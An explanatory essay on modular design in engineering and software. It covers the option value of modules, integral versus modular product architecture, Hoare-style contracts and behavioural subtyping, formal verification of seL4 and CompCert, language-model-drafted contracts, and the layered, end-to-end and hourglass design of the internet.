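In *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, Baldwin and Clark (2006) later gave three purposes for dividing a design into modules: to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel and to accommodate future uncertainty. These are close to the benefits Parnas listed, but Baldwin and Clark added a way to put a value on accommodating uncertainty.

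### What the freedom to choose is worth

In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something. Modular designs create options because engineers can try a new version of one module and keep the old one if the new one is worse. Mark Nottingham, in notes on *Design Rules*, quotes its claim that the rights to mix and match modules are "options with quantifiable value". According to *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, a design process has option value when, among other conditions, its outcome is uncertain beforehand and people can rank the outcomes afterwards and act on the ranking.

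Suppose a company redesigns a whole computer. Let *X* be the value of the new design minus the value of the old one, and assume that *X* is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The company adopts the new design only if *X* is positive, so its average gain is

E[max(*X*, 0)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ.

Now suppose the computer consists of *j* equal modules. The model assumes that the value of the system is the sum of the values of its modules, and that the gains from redesigning different modules are independent and normally distributed. The variances of independent gains add up, so each module has a variance of σ²/*j* and a standard deviation of σ/√*j*. The company can accept or reject each new module separately, which gives an average gain of 0.4σ/√*j* per module. For all the modules together, the average gain is

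*j* × 0.4σ/√*j* = 0.4σ√*j*.

Splitting the design into *j* modules therefore multiplies the value of one round of experiments by √*j*. With 25 modules the factor is 5. If σ is $10 million, the company gains about $4 million on average from redesigning the computer as a whole and about $20 million from redesigning it as 25 modules.

The extra value comes from being able to accept good changes without the bad ones. Suppose a new disk drive would add $3 million to the computer's value and a new processor would reduce it by $5 million. A company that must accept or reject both together will reject them and miss out on the better drive.

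The company can gain more by having several teams try to improve the same module and keeping the best result. If *s* is the standard deviation for one module, the average gain is 0.40*s* from one attempt, 0.68*s* from two and 1.54*s* from ten. Each extra attempt costs as much as the last but adds less. In a thought experiment based on the System/360, Baldwin and Clark found that a modular system could be worth 25 or more times as much as a comparable integral one.

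These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If new modules tend to disappoint together, the company gains less by choosing among them. Suppose the gains from every pair of modules have correlation ρ and σ for the whole computer stays the same. The factor is then √(*j*/(1 + (*j* − 1)ρ)). For 25 modules, it falls from 5 to 2.7 when ρ is 0.1, and to 1.4 when ρ is 0.5. *The Valuation of Modular Projects* (Rodrigues and Armada, 2005) extends Baldwin and Clark's approach to include correlations and the option to delay the split.

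The assumption that the values of separate improvements add up is often wrong too. A faster processor may be worth very little without faster memory, so someone who judged it by itself would reject it, even though the two together would be a large improvement. With an old and a new version of each of 25 modules, there are more than 33 million possible computers, too many to test. Engineers can judge modules one at a time only if the design rules cover nearly all the ways one module affects another.

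σ is also very hard to find. An analyst can estimate the volatility of a share from its past prices, but most designs have no market price. People who tried to apply the model often asked how to get σ, and there is no good general answer.

Despite these objections, being able to choose each module separately is never worse, before costs, than having to take all of them or none, because taking all or none is still an option. This holds for any distribution and any correlation. The model therefore gives good reason to expect some benefit from splitting a design that will go through many rounds of improvement, but it is a poor way to forecast the size of that benefit.

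### Subtracting the costs

Clark and Baldwin calculate each module's net option value from how much a new design might improve it, how much each experiment costs and how visible the module is to the others. They add up these values and subtract the cost of creating the modular architecture. The investment is worthwhile if the result is positive.

In the example, suppose that designing and testing a new version of one module costs $0.3 million, and that a complete redesign costs $7.5 million, 25 times as much. On average, a company that redesigns the computer as a whole then loses about $3.5 million, while one that redesigns it as 25 modules gains about $12.5 million and can afford to spend up to that much on the modular architecture. At these costs, making about four attempts at each module would be best, raising the average net gain per module from $0.5 million to about $0.9 million.

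Now suppose the other 24 modules all depend on the details of one module, so that anyone who changes it has to redesign them too. The cost of adopting a new version rises to $7.5 million, while the average gain from one attempt is still only $0.8 million. This is another argument for Parnas's rule. Designers should hide the decisions they may gain a lot by changing, and make design rules out of the ones they expect to leave alone.

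Ulrich (1995), in *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, argued that modular products require more effort early on, when designers define the interfaces and set targets for each component. After that, separate teams can design and test the components almost independently. The final tests are mostly a check for unexpected interactions, which the team can usually fix by changing one or two components. Designers of an integral product spend less effort on the overall plan but must stay in constant contact while they work out the details. They also spend longer adjusting the finished product, because improving its performance usually means changing many components.

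The designers may also put the boundaries in the wrong place. If five teams have written modules that read the packed characters directly, hiding the packing later means rewriting code in all five, and a larger move can take years, as it did in Chrome. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin studied evidence from the software industry in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution* and found that tightly coupled components were harder to maintain and add to. Splitting a large module later is usually easier than moving a boundary that several teams already rely on, so designers who are unsure where a boundary belongs have good reason to wait.

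### When an integral design is better

Ulrich compared two trailers with the same six functions. In the modular trailer, each function has its own component. A box protects the cargo from the weather, a hitch connects the trailer to the vehicle, a fairing reduces drag, a bed supports the cargo, springs hold up the structure and wheels transfer the load to the road. The integral trailer has a shell made of slotted upper and lower halves. The strip of material between two slots works as a spring, and the cargo hangs on straps from the springs in the upper half. The upper half therefore keeps out the rain and helps carry the load.

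Ulrich calls a product modular if each function has its own component and the interfaces between components are not coupled. Two components are coupled if a useful change to one forces a change to the other. If a trailer's box has a slot that fits the bed exactly, for example, making the bed thicker to carry heavier loads also requires a new box. A different joint would let either part change by itself.

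A modular design works well for improving something that depends on one part of the product, such as the brightness of a trailer's tail light. A supplier may have been refining the same lamp for years, and a team working on a new lamp can test it without the rest of the trailer. But fuel efficiency depends on the shape and weight of nearly every part. Ulrich argued that designers can optimise this kind of overall performance only with an integral architecture.

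They do it mainly by packing parts tightly and by giving one part several functions, as in the transmission case that Whitney described. An ordinary motorcycle has a steel frame separate from the engine and transmission. On several high-performance motorcycles, the aluminium casing of the engine and transmission is strong enough to act as the frame, so the motorcycle needs no separate one. In a car, the wheel, brakes, suspension and fender fit so closely together that there is barely room for the wheel to move. As a result, even a slight change to the wheel cover can force engineers to substantially redesign the brake disc.

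Low cost can favour an integral design too, because it can make a product smaller and lighter. This saves more money at very high production volumes, where materials are a larger share of the cost. Ulrich gives disposable pens, razors and single-use cameras as examples. Standard components can instead favour a modular design. They are usually cheaper because suppliers make so many of them, even if a standard power supply provides a little more power than a product needs.

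In the option model, splitting a design also has little value if nobody will want to change the parts, or if each experiment costs more than it is likely to return. A programmer who needs an index once and can write the program in a week has no reason to design it for different ways of storing lines. *Modularity and Innovation* (2004) traces the recent debate between modular and integrated design back to Simon's idea that decomposable systems evolve faster. That advantage matters most for a product that will go through many generations. An integral design is better when overall performance or cost per unit matters more than later changes, or when designers don't yet understand the interactions well enough to write rules that will last.

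Ulrich thought that no single architecture is always best and that most real products mix modular and integral design. The motorcycle without a separate frame can still have a modular ignition system, with its own spark plugs, wiring and coil, because modularity there reduces performance only slightly. The right choice can also differ between levels of the same product. The inside of a tyre is highly integral, but a trailer company can treat the whole tyre as a module, because the tyre and the wheel rim meet at a standard interface.

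## Stating what each part promises

In Parnas's index program, groups could start separate work once they had agreed on the functions' names and the number and types of values each one takes. That agreement is enough to make the modules fit together, but the groups also need contracts to make them work.

Suppose a bank's software has a function that moves money between accounts, which programmers declare like this:

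`transfer(from: Account, to: Account, amount: Integer)`

This line is the function's *type signature*. A compiler can check every use of the function against it and will reject a program that passes a customer's name as the amount. But a function with this signature could do nothing, or move the money in the wrong direction. Someone who asks it to transfer −£100 to a stranger might receive £100, and the signature doesn't show whether that is possible. Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, give the example of a stack and a queue, two ways of storing a collection. The functions for adding and removing an item might have identical signatures in both. But a stack returns the newest item first and a queue returns the oldest, so a program written for one is unlikely to work with the other.

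### Preconditions and postconditions

The computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced a notation for stating more than this. He wrote

*P* {*Q*} *R*

to mean that if *P* is true before the program *Q* starts, *R* will be true when it finishes. *P* is the *precondition* and *R* the *postcondition*.

Let *a* and *b* be the two balances, *A* and *B* their values before the transfer, and *n* the amount. The body of the function has two steps. It sets *a* to *a* − *n* and then sets *b* to *b* + *n*. The bank wants

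*a* = *A* and *b* = *B* and 0 < *n* ≤ *A* {*a* := *a* − *n*; *b* := *b* + *n*} *a* = *A* − *n* and *b* = *B* + *n*

Hoare's rule for a step such as *x* := *f* is that whatever must be true of *x* afterwards must be true of *f* beforehand, so we can work backwards from the result we want. At the end, *b* must equal *B* + *n*. The last step gives *b* the value *b* + *n*, so *b* must equal *B* before that step. In the same way, *a* must equal *A* before the first step. The precondition includes both requirements, so the code does what the bank wants for every pair of balances and every amount, whereas testing would check only the transfers tried.

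The proof never used the condition on *n*, which is there to keep every balance from falling below zero. Nonnegative balances are an *invariant*, a property that must hold before and after every operation. Requiring *n* ≤ *A* keeps the sender's balance from going negative, and requiring *n* > 0 prevents anyone from draining the other account with a negative amount.

Writing the conditions down also exposes an easily missed case, in which both accounts are the same. The postcondition would then require one balance to equal both *A* − *n* and *A* + *n*, which is impossible. If the function read both balances before storing either result, the customer would end up with *n* more than before. Hoare listed pointers, which allow two names to refer to the same data, among the features that make proofs difficult.

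Finally, nothing so far stops the function from emptying a third account as well. Liskov and Wing therefore have programmers list what each function may modify, and everything not on the list has to stay as it was. The whole contract is:

| | |
|---|---|
| Requires | The two accounts are different, and the amount is more than zero and no more than the sender's balance |
| Ensures | The sender's balance falls by the amount and the receiver's rises by it |
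| May change | These two balances only |

### Chaining two contracts

According to Hoare's rule of composition, if the first program's postcondition is the second program's precondition, then running them in order leads from the first program's precondition to the second's postcondition. The first program may also guarantee more than the second needs.

Say a company has £80 in account *a* and nothing in *b*, and wants to send £30 from *a* through *b* to *c*. The first transfer requires that *a* hold at least £30, which it does. Afterwards *b* holds £30, which is what the second transfer requires. At the end *a* holds £50, *b* is empty again and *c* has gained £30. We can work this out from the contract without looking at the code. We need its list of what each transfer may change, because otherwise the second transfer might also change *a*. We can also see from the contract that the order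 matters, because the transfer from *b* to *c* would break its precondition if it came first.

Specifications save programmers a lot of reading. Liskov (1987), in *Data Abstraction and Hierarchy*, points out that someone who checks a program by reading the code of every function it calls must also read the code of the functions that those functions call, and so on. With specifications, the reader needs only those of the functions the program calls directly, and they are much shorter than the code.

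### Who is to blame

The bank's software can fail because a caller requests an impossible transfer or because the function mishandles a reasonable one. In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) compared software contracts to the agreement between a courier in Paris and a customer. The customer must pay 100 francs and provide a package that weighs no more than 5 kilograms and has no side longer than 2 metres. The courier must deliver it within four hours. If the package weighs 8 kilograms, the courier has no obligation to deliver it.

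In software, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition is a bug in the function. Eiffel, the programming language Meyer designed, can check both conditions while a program runs. By default it checks only preconditions, because the functions in a library have usually had more testing than the new programs that call them.

Meyer opposed the common advice to check everything everywhere, which he thought made programs more complicated and therefore more likely to go wrong. His rule was that a condition should be in either the precondition or the body of the function, but never both. The bank's programmers could leave the balance check to callers, as in the contract above, or they could have `transfer` accept any amount and return a refusal when there isn't enough money. Meyer favored whichever arrangement makes the whole program simplest. If most callers would handle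 a shortage in the same way, the function should do it for them. If they would handle it differently, each has to write its own handling anyway.

His rule works best when the same organisation writes both sides. He described a contract "between honest parties", but a bank can't assume that everyone who sends it a request is honest. A function that handles those requests needs a weak precondition and must do its own checking.

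### Replacing one module with another

Contracts also determine when someone can replace a module. The first step toward this was to attach contracts to data as well as to single functions. Barbara Liskov later recalled that the idea of a module was "somewhat nebulous" in the papers on modularity she read in the early 1970s. She noticed that many of the modules the papers discussed defined types of data. She and Stephen Zilles developed this observation into the *abstract data type*, a type defined by the operations programmers can perform on it. They called the code that implements one an "operation cluster".

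For example, a set of whole numbers might have operations to create an empty set, insert a number, test whether a number is present and report the size. The programmer can store the numbers in a list or some other form, but only code in the cluster may access that form directly. Parnas's Line Storage module works like this too. In Liskov's language, CLU, the compiler enforced the restriction. She noted that some other languages relied on people reading the code to enforce it, which she thought might be manageable for a new program but would quickly become less reliable as people modified the program.

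Lists and sets both have operations for inserting items and reporting their size, but a list can't replace a set. Inserting 7 twice into an empty set gives a size of 1, while doing the same to an empty list gives a size of 2. Liskov and Wing's rule, often called the substitution principle, is that anything a user can prove about the original type from its specification must also be true of the replacement. For example, a "bag" is a collection whose removal operation may return any item in it. A stack can replace a bag because the bag's specification allows returning the newest item. The rule doesn't protect a user who has noticed that a particular bag always returns the oldest item and relies on that, because the specification doesn't guarantee it.

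Under the rule, a replacement for a single function may require less and guarantee more. Meyer reached the same conclusion by thinking about subcontractors. If the Paris courier hands its parcels to another firm, that firm may accept heavier packages or deliver in three hours. It may not refuse packages over 4 kilograms, because the customer doesn't know about that limit.

Liskov and Wing's definition also covers promises about how an object may change over time. An array can't replace a sequence, even if reading from both gives the same results, because users of a sequence expect it never to change. Earlier definitions mostly ignored operations that the replacement adds. Liskov and Wing showed that this is unsafe when programs share data, because one program could use an added operation to do something the others assumed was impossible.

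### Proving contracts for real systems

A proof that code fulfils its contract depends on assumptions about the machine that runs it. Hoare illustrated this with a computer whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Depending on its design, adding 1 to 3 might stop the program, give 3 or give 0. Our proof about `transfer` assumed ordinary arithmetic. On a machine where numbers wrap around to zero, a payment into an account close to the largest possible balance could leave it almost empty. Hoare advised programmers to state any such assumption as a precondition.

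Researchers have since proved that working systems meet their contracts. seL4 is a *microkernel*, an operating system's core reduced to a few essential functions. Klein, Derrin and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code does what its specification requires, and concluded that it will never crash or perform an unsafe operation. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. The proof script, which people wrote by hand and a computer checked, ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of verified code.

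The whole seL4 project took about 25 person-years. At the same rate, the Linux kernel's 42.6 million lines would take about 140,000 person-years. The comparison is crude because seL4's total includes research and tools that later projects could reuse, but it explains why people have mostly proved small programs correct.

The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. The project later extended the proofs to the binary code that the computer runs. An automatic tool now verifies the output of the compiler and linker, although it worked only at moderate optimisation levels when the project described it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including those about handwritten assembly code, boot code, cache management and DMA, the mechanism that lets devices write directly to memory. It also lists the assumption that the hardware behaves as the formal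 model predicts. Engineers use the list to find the parts to review by hand.

Another approach is to prove the compiler correct. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a machine-checked proof that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program they translate. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They compiled randomly generated C programs with several compilers and looked for programs whose results differed. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tried crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

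CompCert's mistranslations came from parts that the proof did not cover. Several were in the first stage, which reads the C source and was unverified at the time. In two other cases, CompCert produced an instruction with a number too large for the 16 bits available. The formal description of the processor left out that limit because its designers expected a later tool, the assembler, to catch such errors, and it did. The researchers found bugs in the optimising stages of all the other compilers, but found no such bugs in CompCert. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they could not make CompCert's development version mistranslate anything.

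### Contracts drafted by language models

Even safety-critical code rarely has machine-checkable contracts, because people have to write them. In *Partial Contracts Suffice*, Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026) had language models write contracts for C functions to find out whether a change to a function would break the code that calls it. They cite a study of major operating systems in which 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the fixes examined were themselves incorrect.

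In one method, a model proposes a contract for the old version of a function, and a verification tool tries to prove that the old code satisfies it. If the proof fails, the model gets the details of the failure and tries again, up to five times. The tool then replaces the old function with its contract and checks that the new version agrees with the contract on whatever the caller uses. A wrong guess does no harm, because the tool relies only on contracts it has verified.

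In one example, a function called `shrink` should subtract 2 from both the width and height of a box. The old version changes only the width, and the new one changes both. A second function, `usable_width`, calls `shrink` and reads only the width. The model's contract guarantees that the width falls by 2 but does not cover the height, which is enough to prove that the correction cannot affect `usable_width`.

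The team tried three models on 51 programs of about 20 lines each and obtained contracts that passed the checks for 36, 40 and 36 of them. An earlier tool, AutoSpec, had managed 31, though the two tools define success differently. The team then asked the models to strengthen their contracts, and 45 of the 53 contracts they could compare were no stronger than the first draft. This is weak evidence that the drafts had left out nothing important, because the models started from those drafts and kept to the same kinds of statement.

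A contract can pass the check and still be nearly useless. If its precondition can never be true, the tool verifies it without examining the function's code. The team's software detects this and reports the result as inconclusive. A postcondition that is always true, such as "the width equals itself", also passes. The contract for `shrink` has a milder form of the problem, since it doesn't help anyone who needs to know the height.

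A contract drafted from existing code can also include the code's bugs. A model that tried to describe the old `shrink` completely could write that the height stays the same. The verification tool would accept this, because it is true of the old code, and would then report the correction as a violation. A proof only shows that the code meets the contract, so someone still has to decide whether the contract is what people want. When the contract is short, this is easier than reviewing the code.

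### What contracts usually leave out

Meyer's courier has four hours to deliver the package, but few software contracts include a deadline. In Hoare's notation, a program that runs forever fulfils every contract, because the postcondition has to be true only if the program finishes. Liskov and Wing's rule also does not cover promises that something will eventually happen. Charalambous and colleagues do not check whether a new version runs forever on an input the old one could handle.

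Even when a program finishes, its speed is a separate question. Liskov wrote that a caller can accept any correct implementation that is fast enough, but specifications usually don't state what counts as "fast enough". Parnas's Circular Shifter could store every shift, which would use more memory, or work out each character on demand, which would take more time. Both versions would fulfil the same contract, but either could slow down other modules on the same computer. Hoare thought it was probably better to prove that results are correct and let the computer give a warning if a program runs out of room.

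A postcondition also doesn't cover failures that stop a function before it finishes. If the computer loses power after `transfer` has reduced one balance and before it has increased the other, the money disappears, but `transfer` hasn't broken its postcondition. The bank needs a further promise that either both changes take effect or neither does.

When several programs run at once, a precondition can stop holding after a caller has checked it. Meyer gave the example of a queue with limited space. One program checks that there is room, but another fills the queue before the first can add its item. A customer's balance could likewise change between the check and the transfer. Meyer concluded that preconditions may need a different meaning when programs run in parallel.

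The contract for `transfer` also doesn't specify who may make the request. A thief who requests £30 from an account that holds £80 meets its precondition as well as the owner does. Similarly, the proof that seL4's code matches its specification did not show that the kernel enforces access control correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a separate proof of that in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

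## Arranging parts in layers: the internet

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described an early layered system in *The structure of the THE-multiprogramming system* (1968). His group of six people, working about half time at the Technological University in Eindhoven, wrote an operating system that ran a steady flow of programs for the university. They built it in levels:

| Level | What it does | What the levels above can ignore |
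|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shares the processor among the running programs | How many processors there are |
| 1 | Moves data between main memory and a magnetic drum | Where each piece of data is stored |
| 2 | Handles conversations with the operator's console | That all the programs share one console |
| 3 | Runs the printer, tape readers and other devices | Which physical device is in use |
| 4 | Users' programs | |

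Dijkstra put the operator at level 5, "not implemented by us".

Each part went above the parts it needed. The group wanted to keep the text of operator messages on the drum because it might take up a lot of space, so the console had to go above the level that manages the drum. The devices went above the console because a program that runs a printer must be able to report a fault to the operator.

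The levels made testing much easier. The group tested each one thoroughly before adding the next. The clock and the drum both interrupted the processor at unpredictable moments. Suppose a clock interrupt might cause trouble in 20 situations and a drum interrupt in 30. Handling them in separate levels would require 50 tests, but a single piece of code that handled both might require 600. Once level 0 worked, the clock mattered so little to the levels above that one tester forgot it existed.

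Dijkstra's own verdict deserves some caution, because he promised a flawless system before testing was finished. When people in the software industry told him that the method worked only because the project was small, he replied that larger projects need structure even more. In *Structure of an extendable operating system*, he added that each new layer is easier to add than the last, because the layers below provide something closer to the machine the designers want.

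He also admitted a major mistake. For too long, the group had designed the system as if every device would work, and it ran into "nasty problems" when it finally considered breakdowns. The designers of the internet had to plan for breakdowns from the start, because in a network of many machines with different owners, something is always broken.

### One packet's journey

Cablefax's *How the Internet's Architecture Got Its Hourglass Shape* lists six layers of the internet. From top to bottom, they are particular applications such as a browser, application protocols such as HTTP, transport protocols such as TCP, the network protocol IP, link protocols such as Ethernet, and the physical connection.

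Suppose Chrome has connected to a server and requests a photograph. After encryption, the request is about 500 bytes long. As the request passes down through the laptop, each layer treats what it receives from above as a sealed package and adds its own label.

| Layer | What it adds | What it uses | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP | The request itself | The name of the photograph | How the request will travel |
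| TCP | At least 20 bytes, including a checksum and a port number for the program at each end | Which data the other end has acknowledged | What the data means and which route it takes |
| IP | At least 20 bytes, including the addresses of the two computers | The destination address | Whether earlier packets arrived |
| Wi-Fi link | A label addressed to the next machine, and a check for damage | Which machine is next | Where the packet is finally going |
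| Radio | Nothing | The bits | Everything else |

The laptop sends the packet by radio to the home router. The router checks it for damage, removes the Wi-Fi label and reads the destination address in the IP label. It chooses the next machine and adds a new label for the next link, which may be a fibre or a telephone line. Every router on the way does much the same. In principle, a router doesn't need to read anything from the layers above IP, so it can carry packets for applications that didn't exist when it was built.

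At the server, the software removes the labels in reverse order and passes the request to the web server program. The photograph then travels back the same way. Ethernet normally carries at most 1,500 bytes at a time, so a photograph of 3 million bytes needs about 2,000 packets. If the network loses one, IP does nothing and TCP resends it.

The middle of the network is not designed to guarantee delivery. The usual justification comes from *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984).

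### Checks at the ends

Their main example is a program that has to copy a file from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B without damaging it. The program reads the file from A's disk and passes it to the network software, which divides it into packets. The network carries the packets to B, where the software reassembles the file and writes it to the disk. At least five things can go wrong:

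1. The disk at A returns incorrect data.
2. Software on either computer makes a mistake while copying the data.
3. The processor or memory of either computer has a momentary fault.
4. The network loses, alters or repeats a packet.
5. One of the computers crashes partway through.

The designer could strengthen every step with duplicate copies, retries and crash recovery. But this would require all the software to be correct, including software that other people wrote, and it would take a lot of extra work to protect against rare failures.

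The alternative is to store a *checksum* with the file, a short number computed from its contents that will almost certainly change if the contents do. After writing the file to its disk, B reads the copy back, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two checksums match, the transfer is complete; otherwise, A starts again.

If the network's owner guarantees that every packet will arrive intact, the fourth threat disappears, but the other four remain, so the program still needs its checksum. The checksum already protected the program against the fourth threat, so the guarantee makes retries rarer but does not make the result more correct. More generally, the paper argues that a network cannot completely provide a function that depends on the knowledge and help of the applications at its ends.

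A case at MIT shows what can happen when programmers rely on the network instead. Machines called gateways connected several local networks, and each gateway attached a checksum to a packet before sending it on. Application programmers knew about the checksums and assumed that the network was reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied from one area of its memory to another. The next link's checksum could not detect the swaps because the gateway computed it after they had happened.

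At that rate, a file of 50,000 bytes had about a one in twenty chance of damage each time it went through. Programmers repeatedly sent the source files of an operating system through the faulty gateway, and some of the files became corrupted. The owners had to correct them by comparing them with old printed listings. Every checksum had worked as designed, but together they did not provide the protection the programmers thought they had.

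The same reasoning applies to other functions. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, notified the sender whenever it delivered a message to the receiving computer. This was of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the other program had acted on the message, and only that program could provide it. A network can also remove duplicate packets, but it can't detect the duplication when an impatient user sends the same request twice. For the `transfer` function in the previous section, this would mean two payments, so the bank has to detect repeated requests itself.

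### When lower layers should help

Saltzer and colleagues thought lower layers should still play some part in handling errors. They considered a network that loses one packet in a hundred. If the program checks only the complete file, an attempt to send *n* packets succeeds with probability 0.99^*n*. A file of 100 packets needs about 2.7 attempts on average, but a file of 1,000 packets needs about 23,000. Tempus had the same problem with his watches. If the software can resend single packets, the 1,000-packet file takes only about 1,010 packet transmissions.

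Resending lost data in small pieces is therefore essential for speed, and either the application or the network can do it. A Wi-Fi device, for example, resends data within a tiny fraction of a second if the router doesn't acknowledge it, while a retry from the other end of the connection might have to cross an ocean. These local retries also keep TCP from treating losses caused by radio noise as congestion and slowing down.

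But help from a lower layer also has drawbacks. It adds overhead for every application, including those that don't need it, and the lower layer may know too little to do the job well. In a live phone call, it is better to skip a damaged packet than to hold up the conversation while the network fetches a replacement, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. With a recorded message, it is better to wait for the replacement, because the listener can't ask and a short delay in storing the message does no harm. So even when the speech is the same, a designer has to work out who or what is at the ends before deciding where a function belongs.

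According to the paper, deciding how much reliability to build into the network is a trade-off between performance and effort. It recommends starting with what is easy to build and checking whether the remaining errors cause too many retries.

### Trust and the middle of the network

Moors objected in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* that the ends can't provide a complete guarantee either, because a damaged file may happen to have the same checksum as the original. With a 32-bit checksum, this happens for about one in four billion random errors. The objection fairly corrects the word "completely", but it does little to weaken the argument for checking at the ends, because a checksum inside the network has the same weakness and covers less of the file's path.

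Moors's more serious point is that most applications don't follow the end-to-end argument. They rely on TCP, which runs on the receiving computer but doesn't check the copy written to disk. Reading each file back to check it would double the disk work at the receiving end, and most programmers trust their own computer not to damage data much more than they trust the machines in between. Moors concluded that trust is the usual reason for putting reliability in TCP.

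Trust can also be a reason to put a function in the network instead of at the ends. TCP relies on every sender to slow down when the network is congested. Moors thought it naive to expect this on a commercial internet, where a program that refuses to slow down may get more than its share. He argued that the network is responsible for protecting its users from one another and should control congestion itself. The internet still controls congestion mainly at the ends, so the arrangement has survived better than he feared, but he did identify a weakness in it. A check at the ends works well when whoever runs it would suffer from skipping it, whereas skipping congestion control mostly harms other people.

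Clark, who co-wrote the 1984 paper, returned to its argument with Marjory Blumenthal in *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design* (2011), which considers the role of trust in deciding how to build applications. The 1984 paper divided a system into the network and everything else. Clark and Blumenthal point out that this doesn't settle where a server in the middle belongs, such as one that holds email until the recipient collects it. The server is not a router, so it isn't part of the network, but it doesn't seem like an end either.

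According to a draft from the IAB, the committee that oversees the internet's architecture, the principle began as a question about where not to put functions and later came to include openness, user choice and the ease of creating new services. Those may be good reasons to keep the network simple, but the file-transfer example doesn't establish them.

### The narrow waist

Cablefax's six layers contain many applications at the top and many kinds of connection at the bottom, but only one protocol, IP, in the network layer. Engineers therefore draw the internet as an hourglass with IP at its waist. In *Hourglass model question*, the historian Russell (2019) wrote that, as far as he knew, the drawing came from a margarita glass that someone sketched in 1979 for a committee working on a rival set of network standards.

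Connecting ten applications directly to ten kinds of link requires 100 adapters. If they all connect through one common layer, 20 are enough. An eleventh kind of link then needs one new adapter, and every existing application can use it. Clark called such a common layer the *spanning layer*.

The layer in the middle also has to promise the right amount. Beck (2016), in *On the Hourglass Model*, put this in terms of contracts. He called a specification *S*₁ weaker than *S*₂ if everything *S*₁ guarantees follows from *S*₂. Let pre(*S*) be the set of lower-level services on which programmers could build *S*, and post(*S*) the set of applications they could build on top of it. If *S*₁ is weaker than *S*₂, then

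pre(*S*₁) ⊇ pre(*S*₂) and post(*S*₁) ⊆ post(*S*₂).

The stronger layer, *S*₂, makes every guarantee that the weaker layer, *S*₁, makes. Anything that can support *S*₂ can therefore support *S*₁, and any application that can run on *S*₁ can also run on *S*₂, because it needs only the guarantees of *S*₁. Liskov and Wing's rule for replacing one module with another follows the same logic.

IP does not guarantee that packets will arrive by a deadline, so it can run over almost any link, but it cannot support applications that need such a guarantee. If IP promised to deliver every packet within a tenth of a second, engineers could build a remote-control system that depends on that deadline. But they could no longer use satellites in high fixed orbits, because a signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and come down.

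Beck advises designers to decide which applications are necessary and then find the weakest layer that supports them all, which he calls *minimally sufficient*. If the necessary applications are email and file transfer, a layer that delivers every packet once and in order is more than they need, because software at the ends can resend lost packets, discard duplicates and restore the order. If the designers add remote surgery to the list, they may need the deadline and have to give up the satellites.

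Beck gives the example of multicast, in which the network copies one stream of packets to many receivers. Routers must keep track of who is listening, which strengthens the common layer, and no single method works well for both dense and scattered audiences. He thinks this helps explain why multicast never became available across the whole internet. Applications instead send each receiver a separate copy, which wastes capacity but works everywhere.

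The theorem gives only the direction of the effect of weakening the layer, not how many technologies a designer gains, and *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) notes that sometimes the change makes no difference on one side of the layer. The theorem also doesn't show that people will adopt the weaker layer. In the version published in *Communications of the ACM* (2019), Beck hypothesizes that widespread adoption is associated with a layer that is weak, simple, general and sparing in the resources it lets each request use, and he gives informal arguments for this.

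He also separates the hourglass from the end-to-end argument. Moving a function upwards often weakens the common layer, but he says it can also strengthen that layer. He left out his examples for lack of space, so this is hard to assess. If he is right, designers of a common layer can't assume that moving a function to the ends will weaken it, and have to compare the contracts before and after. Designers have since copied the hourglass elsewhere, including in protocols that connect language models to tools.

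### Could a waist form by itself?

Until the early 1990s, IP competed with several other network protocols, including Novell's IPX. In *The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture*, Akhshabi and Dovrolis (2011) used a simulation called EvoArch to try to explain why IP became the only choice.

Its protocols are points in a stack of ten layers. Each new protocol picks the protocols it will use in the layer below at random. The chance of picking any particular one falls steadily from 90 percent at the bottom to 10 percent near the top, because low-level services are useful to nearly everything and high-level ones are specialised. A protocol's value is the sum of the values of the protocols that use it. Two protocols in the same layer compete if enough of the same protocols use both, with a threshold of 60 percent. If *r* is a protocol's value divided by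 that of its strongest competitor, and *r* is below 1, the chance that it dies in a given round is

e^(−*z*·*r*/(1 − *r*)),

where a smaller *z* means fiercer competition. With *z* = 1, a protocol half as valuable as its competitor has a 37 percent chance of dying in each round, while one with 90 percent of the competitor's value has about a 0.01 percent chance.

The stack usually became an hourglass within a few rounds. Near the top, protocols have few users in common and rarely compete. Near the bottom, they have nearly all the same users, so their values are similar and few are eliminated. In the middle, chance gives some protocols many more users than others, and these eliminate their competitors. Akhshabi and Dovrolis ran the model 1,000 times with all the main settings varied at random. In 68 percent of the runs, the stack scored above 0.9 out of 1 on their measure of resemblance to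 an hourglass.

They then multiplied each protocol's value by a random quality factor between 0.8 and 1. In about 30 percent of runs, the longest-lived protocol at the waist was in the bottom half for quality. Dovrolis told Georgia Tech that such protocols are often ones "created early and with just the right set of connections".

Reviewers were divided. According to *Hourglass paper at SIGCOMM '11* (2011), a blog post by someone who helped choose the conference's papers, critics said that the model didn't resemble reality and that building a model to produce a known answer was bad science. One reviewer thought the explanation was simpler, because IP does little besides give every computer an address and there is no reason to have two systems of global addresses. Akhshabi and Dovrolis replied that they had set out to find a few principles that could produce the shape, and that the model had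 also led to conclusions they hadn't built in.

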